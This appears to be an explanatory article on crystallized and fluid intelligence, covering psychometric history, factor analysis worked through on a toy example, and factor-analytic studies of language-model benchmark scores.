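# Stored Knowledge and Novel Reasoning in Language Models: What Ability Profiles Show and Predict

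## What are crystallized and fluid intelligence, and how do the terms apply to language models?

Crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the ability that rests on knowledge and skills a person has already learned. Fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from specific prior learning. A vocabulary quiz mostly measures Gc, while a puzzle made of abstract shapes mostly measures Gf. The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms in print in 1943, and they are now part of the standard account of human mental abilities. Researchers also apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models do some tasks very well and fail at others that look no harder, and a gap between knowledge and reasoning is one possible explanation.

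### From one factor to two

The distinction grew out of an older finding that measures of different abilities tend to correlate positively. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's intelligence rankings with their performance on simple sensory tests, such as telling two nearly identical tones apart. At a village school with 24 pupils, Spearman correlated each of three rankings of intelligence with each of three rankings of sensory discrimination. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38, whereas about half would be expected to be negative if the two kinds of ability were unrelated. At a preparatory school, standing in Classics correlated at 0.66 with pitch discrimination and at 0.63 with musical talent.

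Scores on all the tests in a cognitive battery correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The finding has held up for more than a century. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a review for the OECD, Kyllonen describes it as universal across pairs of cognitive tests.

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws, to varying degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Researchers now call this the general factor, or *g*. A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the correlations among test scores, and a test's loading is the strength of its relation to that factor. Spearman thought *g* left very little for narrower abilities to explain, but even in these data, the two Latin tests shared something that they did not share with the two French tests.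 In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to a larger group of college students and found seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization and reasoning. Later work reconciled the two accounts by placing the general factor above the narrower ones, so that a single score can reflect the general factor, a narrower factor and something specific to the test.

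Intelligence tests of the time depended heavily on words and schooling, and Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence came from his wish to measure *g* without them. Meanwhile, the psychologist Donald Hebb was testing patients after brain surgery and finding that a single score did not show how they had been affected. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, reconstructs from their letters how the two lines of work met at a conference in September 1941. Hebb had already proposed an "intelligence A", direct intellectual power, and an "intelligence B", the lasting ways of seeing and responding that develop from it. Cattell conceded in a letter that Hebb had stated about two-thirds of the theory first, and later maintained that they had reached it independently.

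In Cattell's 1943 definition, fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, whether new or familiar, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of telling things apart in a particular field. These habits formed through fluid ability but no longer depend on it.

Both abilities are now part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the standard hierarchical account of human abilities. It merges the later work of Cattell and John Horn with that of John Carroll, who reanalyzed 460 sets of test data. The lowest level contains around 80 narrow abilities, such as inductive reasoning. The next level contains roughly eight to ten broad ones, including Gf, Gc, visual processing and processing speed. Carroll placed a general factor at the top. Kyllonen estimates that this factor accounts for 30 to 70 percent of the differences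 between people, depending on the test.

### What separates the two in people

Gf and Gc change differently with age, which is evidence against a single cause. *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence* summarizes studies in which processing speed declines almost in a straight line from early adulthood, and reasoning and working memory fall at an accelerating rate, while vocabulary keeps growing until people reach their 60s. The Berlin Aging Study, which *Cognition in Healthy Aging* reviews, tested 516 people aged 70 to 103 and found that perceptual speed, memory and reasoning declined more steeply with age than verbal knowledge and fluency did. The two labels simplify this pattern, because different fluid abilities peak at different ages, as *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* notes.

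Brain injury gives more direct evidence, because it can remove one ability and spare another. One of Hebb's patients, a 30-year-old man, had undergone surgery on his right temporal lobe eight years earlier. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on tests with blocks and mazes, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. Hebb noted that people who knew only the man's manner, conversation and high score on the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test, might easily have concluded that his intelligence was intact. Other adults showed the opposite pattern, with non-verbal abilities well above verbal ones. Injury at birth tended to lower both verbal and non-verbal abilities.

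A much larger modern study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), points the same way. The researchers gave Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the best-established test of fluid intelligence, to 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Each item is a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and the test-taker must find the rule and choose the figure that completes the grid. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and the deficit was larger when the damage was on the right. The frontal patients scored close to normal on naming objects and reading irregular words, which both rely on learned knowledge. The study therefore shows that reasoning can fail while knowledge survives. It could not have shown the reverse, because the researchers had excluded anyone with a serious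 language impairment.

Cattell explained the correlation between the two with investment theory, which holds that people use fluid ability to learn and that crystallized ability is the result. In a letter to Hebb, he compared crystallized ability to a dead coral formation, whose outline shows how far the living process once reached. The theory helps explain the effects of birth injuries that Hebb described, since a child with less fluid ability will also accumulate less knowledge. It also allows for the effect of circumstances, because a child with few chances to learn has little to use fluid ability on. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence in the Formation* connects this point with family background.

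Studies that follow the same people over time have given the theory weaker support. It predicts that people with higher Gf will later gain more Gc. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) reviewed eight earlier longitudinal studies. Several found this effect and one found the opposite, and they judged the evidence for investment theory and its successors largely inconclusive. In their own sample of 341 German pupils, tested a year apart, Gf did not significantly predict growth in Gc.

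Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, compared investment theory directly with its rivals. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Two of their three models contain an equation of this form:

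change in vocabulary = β × earlier vocabulary + γ × earlier reasoning

The β term measures how a person's starting level in an ability affects further growth in that ability, and the γ term measures the effect of the other ability. Investment theory predicts a positive γ in the equation for knowledge but a γ of zero in the equation for reasoning, because it holds that knowledge does not build fluid ability. A pure *g* theory predicts a γ of zero in both equations, because a single underlying capacity grows and raises both scores. Mutualism, the view that abilities help each other develop, predicts a positive γ in both.

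Mutualism fitted the data far better than the other two models. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. The study used only one test per ability and two points in time, so it hardly settles how minds develop. But it suggests that Cattell's account is incomplete, and that knowledge may also improve reasoning.

### What psychologists still dispute

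Mutualism is also relevant to the debate over what *g* is. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two easily confused claims. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity: test scores correlate, and a single number can summarize much of the pattern. Psychological *g* is a mental capacity that causes those correlations. Hardly anyone disputes the statistical regularity, but it can arise in at least three ways without such a capacity.

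The oldest is the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Suppose the mind contains a thousand small, independent and equally important elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, and the whole battery will show a positive manifold even though there is no general ability. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, holds that most tests use the same few control processes, such as holding information in mind and directing attention, so a weakness in those processes limits performance across most tests. In mutualism, abilities that start out uncorrelated can become correlated by helping one another grow.

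Test scores collected at a single time cannot easily distinguish between these accounts, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. Kievit and colleagues therefore needed to test people twice. For the same reason, a positive manifold among language models' scores would not by itself establish that the models share a general capacity.

Psychologists also disagree about whether Gf or Gc lies closer to *g*, and the answer depends on whether they compare broad factors or individual tests. *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) reviews both sides. When researchers pool many reasoning tests into a broad Gf factor, it is often statistically indistinguishable from *g*. Kyllonen likewise calls the two identical or nearly so. Yet among individual tests, vocabulary and general knowledge usually have the highest *g* loadings, above those of puzzles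 designed to measure pure reasoning. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues explained this with investment theory, which holds that people who reason well build larger vocabularies over the years, but the evidence for investment is mixed. Whatever the reason, a test that closely tracks overall ability does not necessarily measure reasoning, in people or machines.

Some psychologists would drop the distinction altogether. Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard proposed in 2005 that the main divisions below *g* are verbal, perceptual and image rotation (the ability to turn shapes in the mind). Their "g-VPR" model sorts abilities by the kind of material involved, whereas Cattell sorted them by how much they depend on learning. It has fitted some sets of test data better than CHC theory has, and Johnson and Gottesman (2006) urged colleagues to "stop talking about fluid and crystallized" in the subtitle of *Clarifying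 process versus structure in human intelligence*. Kyllonen is not persuaded that a slightly better fit on a few datasets is enough. Johnson has since conceded that g-VPR does no better than Carroll's model at finding the natural divisions of the mind, because factor analysis can only find abilities that the chosen tests measure.

Critics of CHC theory argue that it includes too many abilities on thin evidence, much of it from one commercial test series. They also doubt that a profile of separate scores adds much for most people, because *g* explains so much of each score. This doubt matters for language models too, because a capability profile (one model's scores on several separate abilities) is useful only if those abilities vary somewhat independently.

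### Language models as test-takers

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with the network predicting the next fragment of each passage in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment more likely. Developers then train the model further, for example on sample answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. The model's stored knowledge is the facts and procedures that its weights retain from training.

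In ordinary use, the weights no longer change. Anything specific to the task has to fit in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's question, any documents supplied and the text the model has produced so far. Many current models write long intermediate working there before they answer.

Training gives a language model's weights both factual knowledge, such as the capitals of Europe, and the skill of working through a problem in the context window. The distinction between crystallized intelligence (Gc) and fluid intelligence (Gf) therefore doesn't correspond to the distinction between the weights and what happens in the context window.

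Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score means much less if the model's training data contained the test questions, their answers or close variants, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well for the same reason as a student who has seen the exam paper. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from what they call task contamination, where the training data included the practice examples published with the benchmark but not the test questions.

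Contamination weakens the analogy with human testing, because whether a task is novel depends on the test-taker's history as well as on the task. Psychologists know roughly what a person has had the chance to learn, so they can choose a puzzle that few people have practiced and assume that a good score reflects fluid ability. Nobody outside the company can do this for most leading language models, because developers disclose little about their training data and there is far too much of it for anyone to read. For example, Raven's matrices are unfamiliar to most people who take the test, but a language model may have trained on research papers that list the rules behind the puzzles, and on practice books and forum threads that explain the answers. The same item could therefore measure Gf in a person and something much closer to Gc in a model.

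Language models also differ from human subjects as a population to test. People grow up more or less separately, and they aren't designed to do well on Raven's matrices. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of text and that companies tune them with known benchmarks in mind. The human evidence doesn't automatically apply to models either. A model with fixed weights has no ageing curve, and only experiments on models can show whether damage can separate their knowledge from their reasoning.

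### Two meanings of "novel"

Arguments about whether a model "really reasons" often mix up two questions. The first, about the task, is whether the test question or something very like it appeared in the training data. The second, about the process, is whether the model retrieved the answer or worked it out.

A language model can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in two ways. It can recall the answer, 5,050, which appears in many textbooks, or it can work it out by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each add up to 101. So the fact that a question is familiar does not prove that a model retrieved the answer.

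A model may also answer an unfamiliar question by retrieving a stored answer instead of working one out. For example, a model asked for the sum of only the even numbers up to 100 might answer 5,050, the sum of all the whole numbers up to 100, because the wording is so close to that famous problem. The correct answer is 2,550. Small changes to well-known questions can therefore reveal when a model is relying on retrieval.

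Some questions can be answered only by recall. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice item about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which nobody could derive without having met the term. They place questions that require a search through intermediate steps at the other extreme. In such a search, each result determines what to try next and when to stop. They reserve the word "reasoning" for this kind of search, and contrast it with memorization, which reproduces text almost exactly, and with what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations and still works when the wording changes.

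Much of what language models do falls between recall and search. For example, few texts are likely to contain the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, which is 9,453. But many contain the formula n(n + 1)/2, and a model that has learned it needs only to put in 137. The task is new and the model has to calculate the answer, but someone else did the hard part, finding the method, long ago. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the point with a thought experiment about school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by something closer to muscle memory. The thought experiment doesn't establish how many examples it takes for reasoning to become routine.

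People have the same middle ground, and the founders of the theory classed it as crystallized. Hebb wrote that part of adult intelligence may be a "store of solutions" for common problems, such as methods of approach and ways of seeing things. He distinguished developing new patterns of response from using those already developed, which is different from distinguishing intelligence from knowledge. Learned methods also affect scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Sarraf and colleagues note that certain fluid tests have been especially sensitive to the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores from one generation to the next, because those tests depend on rules and people have picked up strategies for them from their culture.

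Learned procedures therefore count as stored knowledge. Novel reasoning is more narrowly defined as working out an answer that the model could not have retrieved or closely copied from its training data. This definition involves both the task and the process, and reasoning can be more or less novel. For example, to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 137 that do not contain the digit 7, a model needs more than the formula for summing consecutive numbers. It must also find the numbers to leave out, add them up without counting 77 twice, and subtract their sum from the total, which gives 7,777. Each step is familiar, but the combination probably is not. How unfamiliar a combination must be to count as novel is partly a matter of choice.

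The two halves of the definition also need different kinds of evidence. Test designers can write new questions that a model is unlikely to have seen, but the answers alone don't show how the model reached them. Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging whether the steps in the model's written working are valid and whether they are faithful to the computation that produced the answer.

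## How does factor analysis turn a table of scores into abilities?

Psychologists use factor analysis to infer factors such as Gf and Gc from test scores. The same arithmetic works on language models because it does not require the test-takers to resemble people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats each benchmark task as a test item and each language model as a respondent, and describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

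### From scores to correlations

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each language model and a column for each benchmark. A score of 60 percent may be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so researchers first standardize each column. They subtract the column's average from every score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A standardized score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average for that benchmark.

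Researchers find the correlation between two benchmarks by multiplying each model's two standardized scores and averaging the products across models. This discards information about how hard each benchmark is and how good the models are overall. If every model gained ten points on a benchmark, its correlations would not change.

Suppose that two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests give these correlations:

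| | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 2 | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Four tests are too few for a real study, but they keep the arithmetic short. All the correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. They are higher within each pair of tests than across pairs, which suggests that the tests may measure two abilities.

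### The common factor model

The common factor model treats every score as a mixture of a few shared factors and something peculiar to the test:

score on a test = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + test-specific error

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) writes this as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one language model's scores, f is the model's standing on each factor, L is the table of loadings and e is the list of errors. "Error" includes random noise and the effects of a benchmark's wording or answer format. Errors on different tests do not correlate, so any correlation between two tests has to come from the factors.

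If there were only one factor, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlation between the two knowledge tests by the correlation between the two reasoning tests would then give the product of all four loadings, and so would multiplying the correlation between Knowledge 1 and Reasoning 1 by the correlation between Knowledge 2 and Reasoning 2. But the first product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so no single factor can produce this table.

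Two factors can reproduce the table exactly. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.894 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.625. Two tests in the same pair then correlate at 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8, and two tests from different pairs correlate at 0.894 × 0.625 × 0.894 = 0.5. Each factor accounts for 80 percent of the variance in its own tests (0.894 squared), and error accounts for the other 20 percent.

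### Principal components leave the error out

Principal component analysis often appears alongside factor analysis, and many studies of language models use it. It computes weighted sums of the scores rather than explaining the scores by underlying factors. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the scores' variance as possible. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. Kearns shows that the equations match those of the factor model with the error set to zero, apart from a technical restriction on the weights.

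An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a component captures. Each standardized test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of four tests add up to 4. In the example, the first component weights all four tests equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the table, 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8. The second component is the contrast between knowledge and reasoning, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8. The last two components are the differences between the two tests in each pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

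The first component therefore accounts for 2.8 out of 4, or 70 percent of the variance. Here that share mostly reflects the average correlation between tests, which is 0.6. Any abilities that rise and fall together across models will produce a large first component, so finding one does not rule out separate abilities. In this case, two separate abilities can produce the table, but a single factor cannot.

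The two methods also differ in what they can explain. Borsboom (2006) points out that component scores are "caused" by the test scores in the same way that a total is caused by its items. A component can therefore summarize a set of scores but can't be the reason for them. Because components leave out the error, they also absorb quirks of individual tests. In the example, the first two components imply a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, when the real figure is 0.8.

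### Choosing the number of factors

The best-known rule for how many factors to keep is the Kaiser criterion, which keeps one factor for each eigenvalue greater than 1. The reasoning is that a component should explain at least as much variance as a single test. In the four-test example, only the first eigenvalue is greater than 1, so the rule misses the second ability. More often, the rule keeps too many factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that sampling error pushes some eigenvalues above 1 even when there is no further factor to find.

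Researchers can choose how many factors to keep with parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965 and which compares the real data with noise. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The researcher then checks whether the first real eigenvalue is larger than the first random ones, usually using their 95th percentile as the cutoff, and does the same for the second, the third, and so on. The researcher stops at the first real eigenvalue that isn't larger and keeps the factors before it.

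The two versions of this method give different results for the example. The component version uses the correlation table unchanged. Random data give a second eigenvalue of about 1, which is larger than the example's 0.8, so this version keeps one component. The factor version first replaces each 1 on the table's diagonal with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the others, about 0.66 here. The eigenvalues become 2.46, 0.46, −0.14 and −0.14. In a large sample, random data treated the same way give values close to zero, so this version keeps the second factor.

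*Searching for G*, a study of a test based on Raven's matrices, warns that the component version tends to find a single component when the real factors correlate highly, and that the factor version can mislead when loadings are below about 0.4. Both work poorly with fewer than 500 test-takers, which is a problem for studies of language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), for example, reports a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variance in a sample of 156 models, and many samples are smaller.

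### Rotation and rival structures

After settling on two factors, a researcher still has to decide what they are. The researcher can plot each test as a point on a graph, with its loadings on the two factors as coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the positions of the points relative to each other, so the correlations the loadings imply stay the same.

Before rotation, all four tests in the example load at 0.81 on the first factor. The knowledge tests load at 0.39 on the second factor and the reasoning tests at −0.39. This looks like a general ability plus a contrast between two kinds of test. Varimax, a widely used rotation, turns the axes until the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible. The knowledge tests then load at 0.84 on one factor and 0.30 on the other, and the reasoning tests have the reverse pattern. Neither factor now looks like a general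 ability, although the data are the same. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, but an oblique rotation allows them to correlate and can recover the earlier solution, with loadings of 0.894 and a correlation of 0.625 between the factors.

Researchers name the factors only after this step, by looking at which tests load on them. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applied varimax to a three-factor model of language models' right and wrong answers. It named one factor "misconception resistance" because TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs, had the highest loading on it. The name is a reasonable guess, but it isn't part of the statistical result.

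All of this is exploratory analysis, in which the data determine every loading. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how closely the implied correlations match the real ones. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, assigned 12 tests to four factors from CHC theory before analyzing the scores of 591 language models. They counted HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning, though someone else might have called it a test of common knowledge. Kearns notes that this four-factor model fit badly, but even a good fit would not have shown that the labels were right.

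Researchers looking for a general factor often use a bifactor model. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* describes this as a model in which each test loads on a general factor and one group factor, and the general factor does not correlate with the group factors. A second-order model also has a general factor, but it affects the tests only through the narrower abilities. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* shows that the second-order model is a more constrained version of the bifactor model.

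At least four structures reproduce the example's correlations, apart from rounding. In the last three, the factors do not correlate with each other.

| Structure | Loadings of the knowledge tests | Loadings of the reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.625 | 0.89 on knowledge | 0.89 on reasoning |
| General factor plus two group factors | 0.71 on general, 0.55 on knowledge | 0.71 on general, 0.55 on reasoning |
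| Every test draws on knowledge | 0.89 on knowledge | 0.56 on knowledge, 0.70 on reasoning |
| Every test draws on reasoning | 0.56 on reasoning, 0.70 on knowledge | 0.89 on reasoning |

These are quite different claims about language models. The third structure would make sense if the reasoning benchmarks contained problems that require background facts. The fourth resembles Cattell's investment theory, in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge. More data from the same four tests could not decide between these claims if the correlations stayed the same. Deciding between them would require other tests or another kind of evidence, such as experiments.

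### Taking out model size

Another way for correlations to mislead is through a third variable. Suppose that all four tests in the example correlate at 0.7 with model size, meaning the number of weights in the network. Statisticians can estimate what the correlation between two tests would be among models of equal size:

correlation with size removed = (original correlation − 0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.7)

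This gives (0.5 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02, across pairs and (0.8 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.61, within pairs. The correlation between knowledge and reasoning is now close to zero, which leaves two separate groups of tests. The eigenvalues are now about 1.65, 1.57, 0.39 and 0.39, so even the Kaiser criterion keeps two components.

Removing the effect of size isn't always the right choice. If larger models do better because size gives them more ability, the subtraction removes some of the ability the researcher set out to measure. But the calculation shows how mixing small and large models in a sample can make two nearly unrelated skills look like one.

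### From factors to scores for each model

The last step is to estimate each language model's score on each factor by multiplying its standardized test scores by a set of weights and adding the results. Suppose a model is one standard deviation above average on both knowledge tests and average on both reasoning tests. With two correlated abilities and the standard regression method, it scores 0.94 on knowledge and 0.10 on reasoning. The reasoning score is slightly above zero because the abilities correlate, so strength in one is weak evidence of strength in the other. If the first principal component is used as a single overall score instead, this model scores 0.60, the same as a model with the knowledge and reasoning results swapped.

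Factor scores are also relative. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the whole procedure to study how 80 language models behave, for example how often they state a plan. They chose the number of factors by the factor version of parallel analysis with 500 simulated datasets, applied varimax, and scaled the scores to average zero, so each score gives a model's standing among those 80. If the researchers added a dozen models that plan more, the other models' planning scores would fall even if their behavior stayed the same.

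### Item response models

Factor analysis needs a fairly complete table, and tables of benchmark scores have many gaps. Krakauer's table of 39 language models and 14 benchmarks was 42 percent full, because developers stop running old benchmarks and don't test early models on new ones. An item response model can work despite the gaps. It comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

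*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach to put language models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI keeps up to date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each language model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve. The expected score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly it rises around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Moving from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The slope works like a loading, since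 scores on a benchmark with a low slope depend only weakly on capability. On a multiple-choice test, the curve also needs a floor, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

A one-dimensional model of this kind assumes a single ability and cannot discover a second. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each test-taker four abilities instead. Each benchmark has a loading on each ability, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability:

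expected score = floor + (1 − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−(sum of loadings × abilities − difficulty)))

This form is called compensatory because a strong skill can make up for a weak one. That may be wrong for some tasks. For example, a model that can't read a diagram will probably fail a geometry problem however well it reasons. The researchers also tried a form in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

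Their work also shows that rival structures arise outside toy examples. Only 6 percent of their table was filled in, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities that explained the scores about equally well. To get one set, the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

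The results also depend on how scores are assumed to rise with ability. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks. When the analysis assumed a straight line, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the factors explained. When it allowed for an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent.

### Differences between models and parts of a model

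These methods rely entirely on differences between test-takers. Borsboom and Dolan made this point in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, in response to an evolutionary theory that treated *g* as a mechanism every human has. They argued that the evidence for *g* concerns why people differ, so it does not support a mechanism that everyone shares.

Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that every model in a sample has equally. Suppose all the models write grammatical English equally well. They will all get the same score on a grammar test, so the scores have no variance and cannot correlate with scores on any other test. Factor analysis will find no grammar factor, even though the ability is real and most other tests depend on it. Krakauer describes a common version of this problem. When the leading models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink and the benchmark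 becomes useless for factor analysis. A factor can therefore disappear because the models have all become good at something.

It is also easy to mistake a single factor for a single mechanism. In a sample of cars, engine power and braking power may correlate strongly because expensive cars tend to have more of both. A factor analysis could put them on one factor, even though the engine and the brakes are separate parts and either can fail alone. Similarly, if developers improve knowledge and reasoning together with each release, we would expect a single factor whether or not the two depend on the same mechanism.

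Direct evidence from people shows that the two kinds of structure can differ. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave 101 young adults nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days each. They compared the usual correlations between people with correlations across each person's days. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. Perceptual speed had a loading of 0.27 on the general factor between people, but −0.06 within the average person after the effects of practice were removed. For almost all of the tasks, the correlations between people predicted these daily changes no better than assuming that each person would perform at their own average.

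Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a factor can be a cause. Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that differences in a factor between people may cause differences in their scores, even though the factor has no causal role within any one person. Naftali Weinberger objected that a factor that causes anything must do so within individuals. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. On the 2003 view, a high score on a reasoning factor could help explain why one language model outperforms another, but not how either solves a problem.

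## What have factor analyses of benchmark scores found?

Most factor analyses of benchmark scores find one large general factor. Researchers disagree about what other factors there are, and their counts range from one factor to eight. None of the studies below recovered Gf and Gc as two separate factors, though several found a division that resembles part of that distinction.

### Three factors in early models

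*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study. It used scores from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The researchers dropped tasks that had too many missing scores or no clear link to a mental ability, which left 27 tasks. One researcher then labeled each task with the main ability it seemed to require.

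The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against the number of factors it uses. This method gave three factors, which together explained 82 percent of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension, core language modeling and reasoning. Comprehension covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage and summarizing news articles. Core language modeling was the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Reasoning covered math problems and two pattern-finding tasks designed to measure fluid reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51.

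The reasoning factor looks somewhat like Gf, but the analysis found no separate knowledge factor. WikiFact, a test of factual recall, loaded 0.82 on comprehension, alongside tasks where the model can read the answer in a passage. TruthfulQA, which the researchers had labeled a knowledge test, loaded 1.03 on reasoning. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) The researchers suggest that models do well on TruthfulQA by working out an answer instead of repeating a common falsehood. Questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, loaded only 0.46 on reasoning, although the researchers had labeled them fluid reasoning.

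The three-factor model also fit poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups.

That check used the same 29 models, however, and a few of them strongly influenced the results. OpenAI's two largest InstructGPT models, early systems tuned to follow instructions, scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning, while no other model scored above 1.1. Squaring the published factor scores shows that these two models account for 78 percent of the variance in reasoning. On language modeling, one small InstructGPT model scored 4 standard deviations below average and accounts for 56 percent of the variance.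 The factors may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained a handful of models more than they reflect language models in general. Instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modeling.

All 29 models predate GPT-4, so the study cannot show whether the three factors exist in current models.

### A direct test of the human scheme

Ilić and Gignac took their factors from the human theory instead of deriving them from the data. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Half the models had about 7 billion weights or fewer, which is small compared with commercial systems.

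Their planned model had a general factor at the top and four narrower factors beneath it: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Three tests measured each narrower factor. In this kind of model, part of each narrower factor's variance comes from the general factor, and the rest is its own. That remaining variance cannot be less than zero, but the estimate was negative for two of the four factors, so the model clearly failed. Negative estimates often occur when factors overlap too much to separate, or when tests are grouped under the wrong factors.

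The researchers then explored the data outside their original plan. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fit badly. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor behind all 12 tests and an extra factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. The extra factor was weaker, with an average loading of 0.50.

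This version fit acceptably on most measures, but only after the researchers let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside the factors. They chose these pairs after seeing the data, so the result describes this sample and still needs testing on another.

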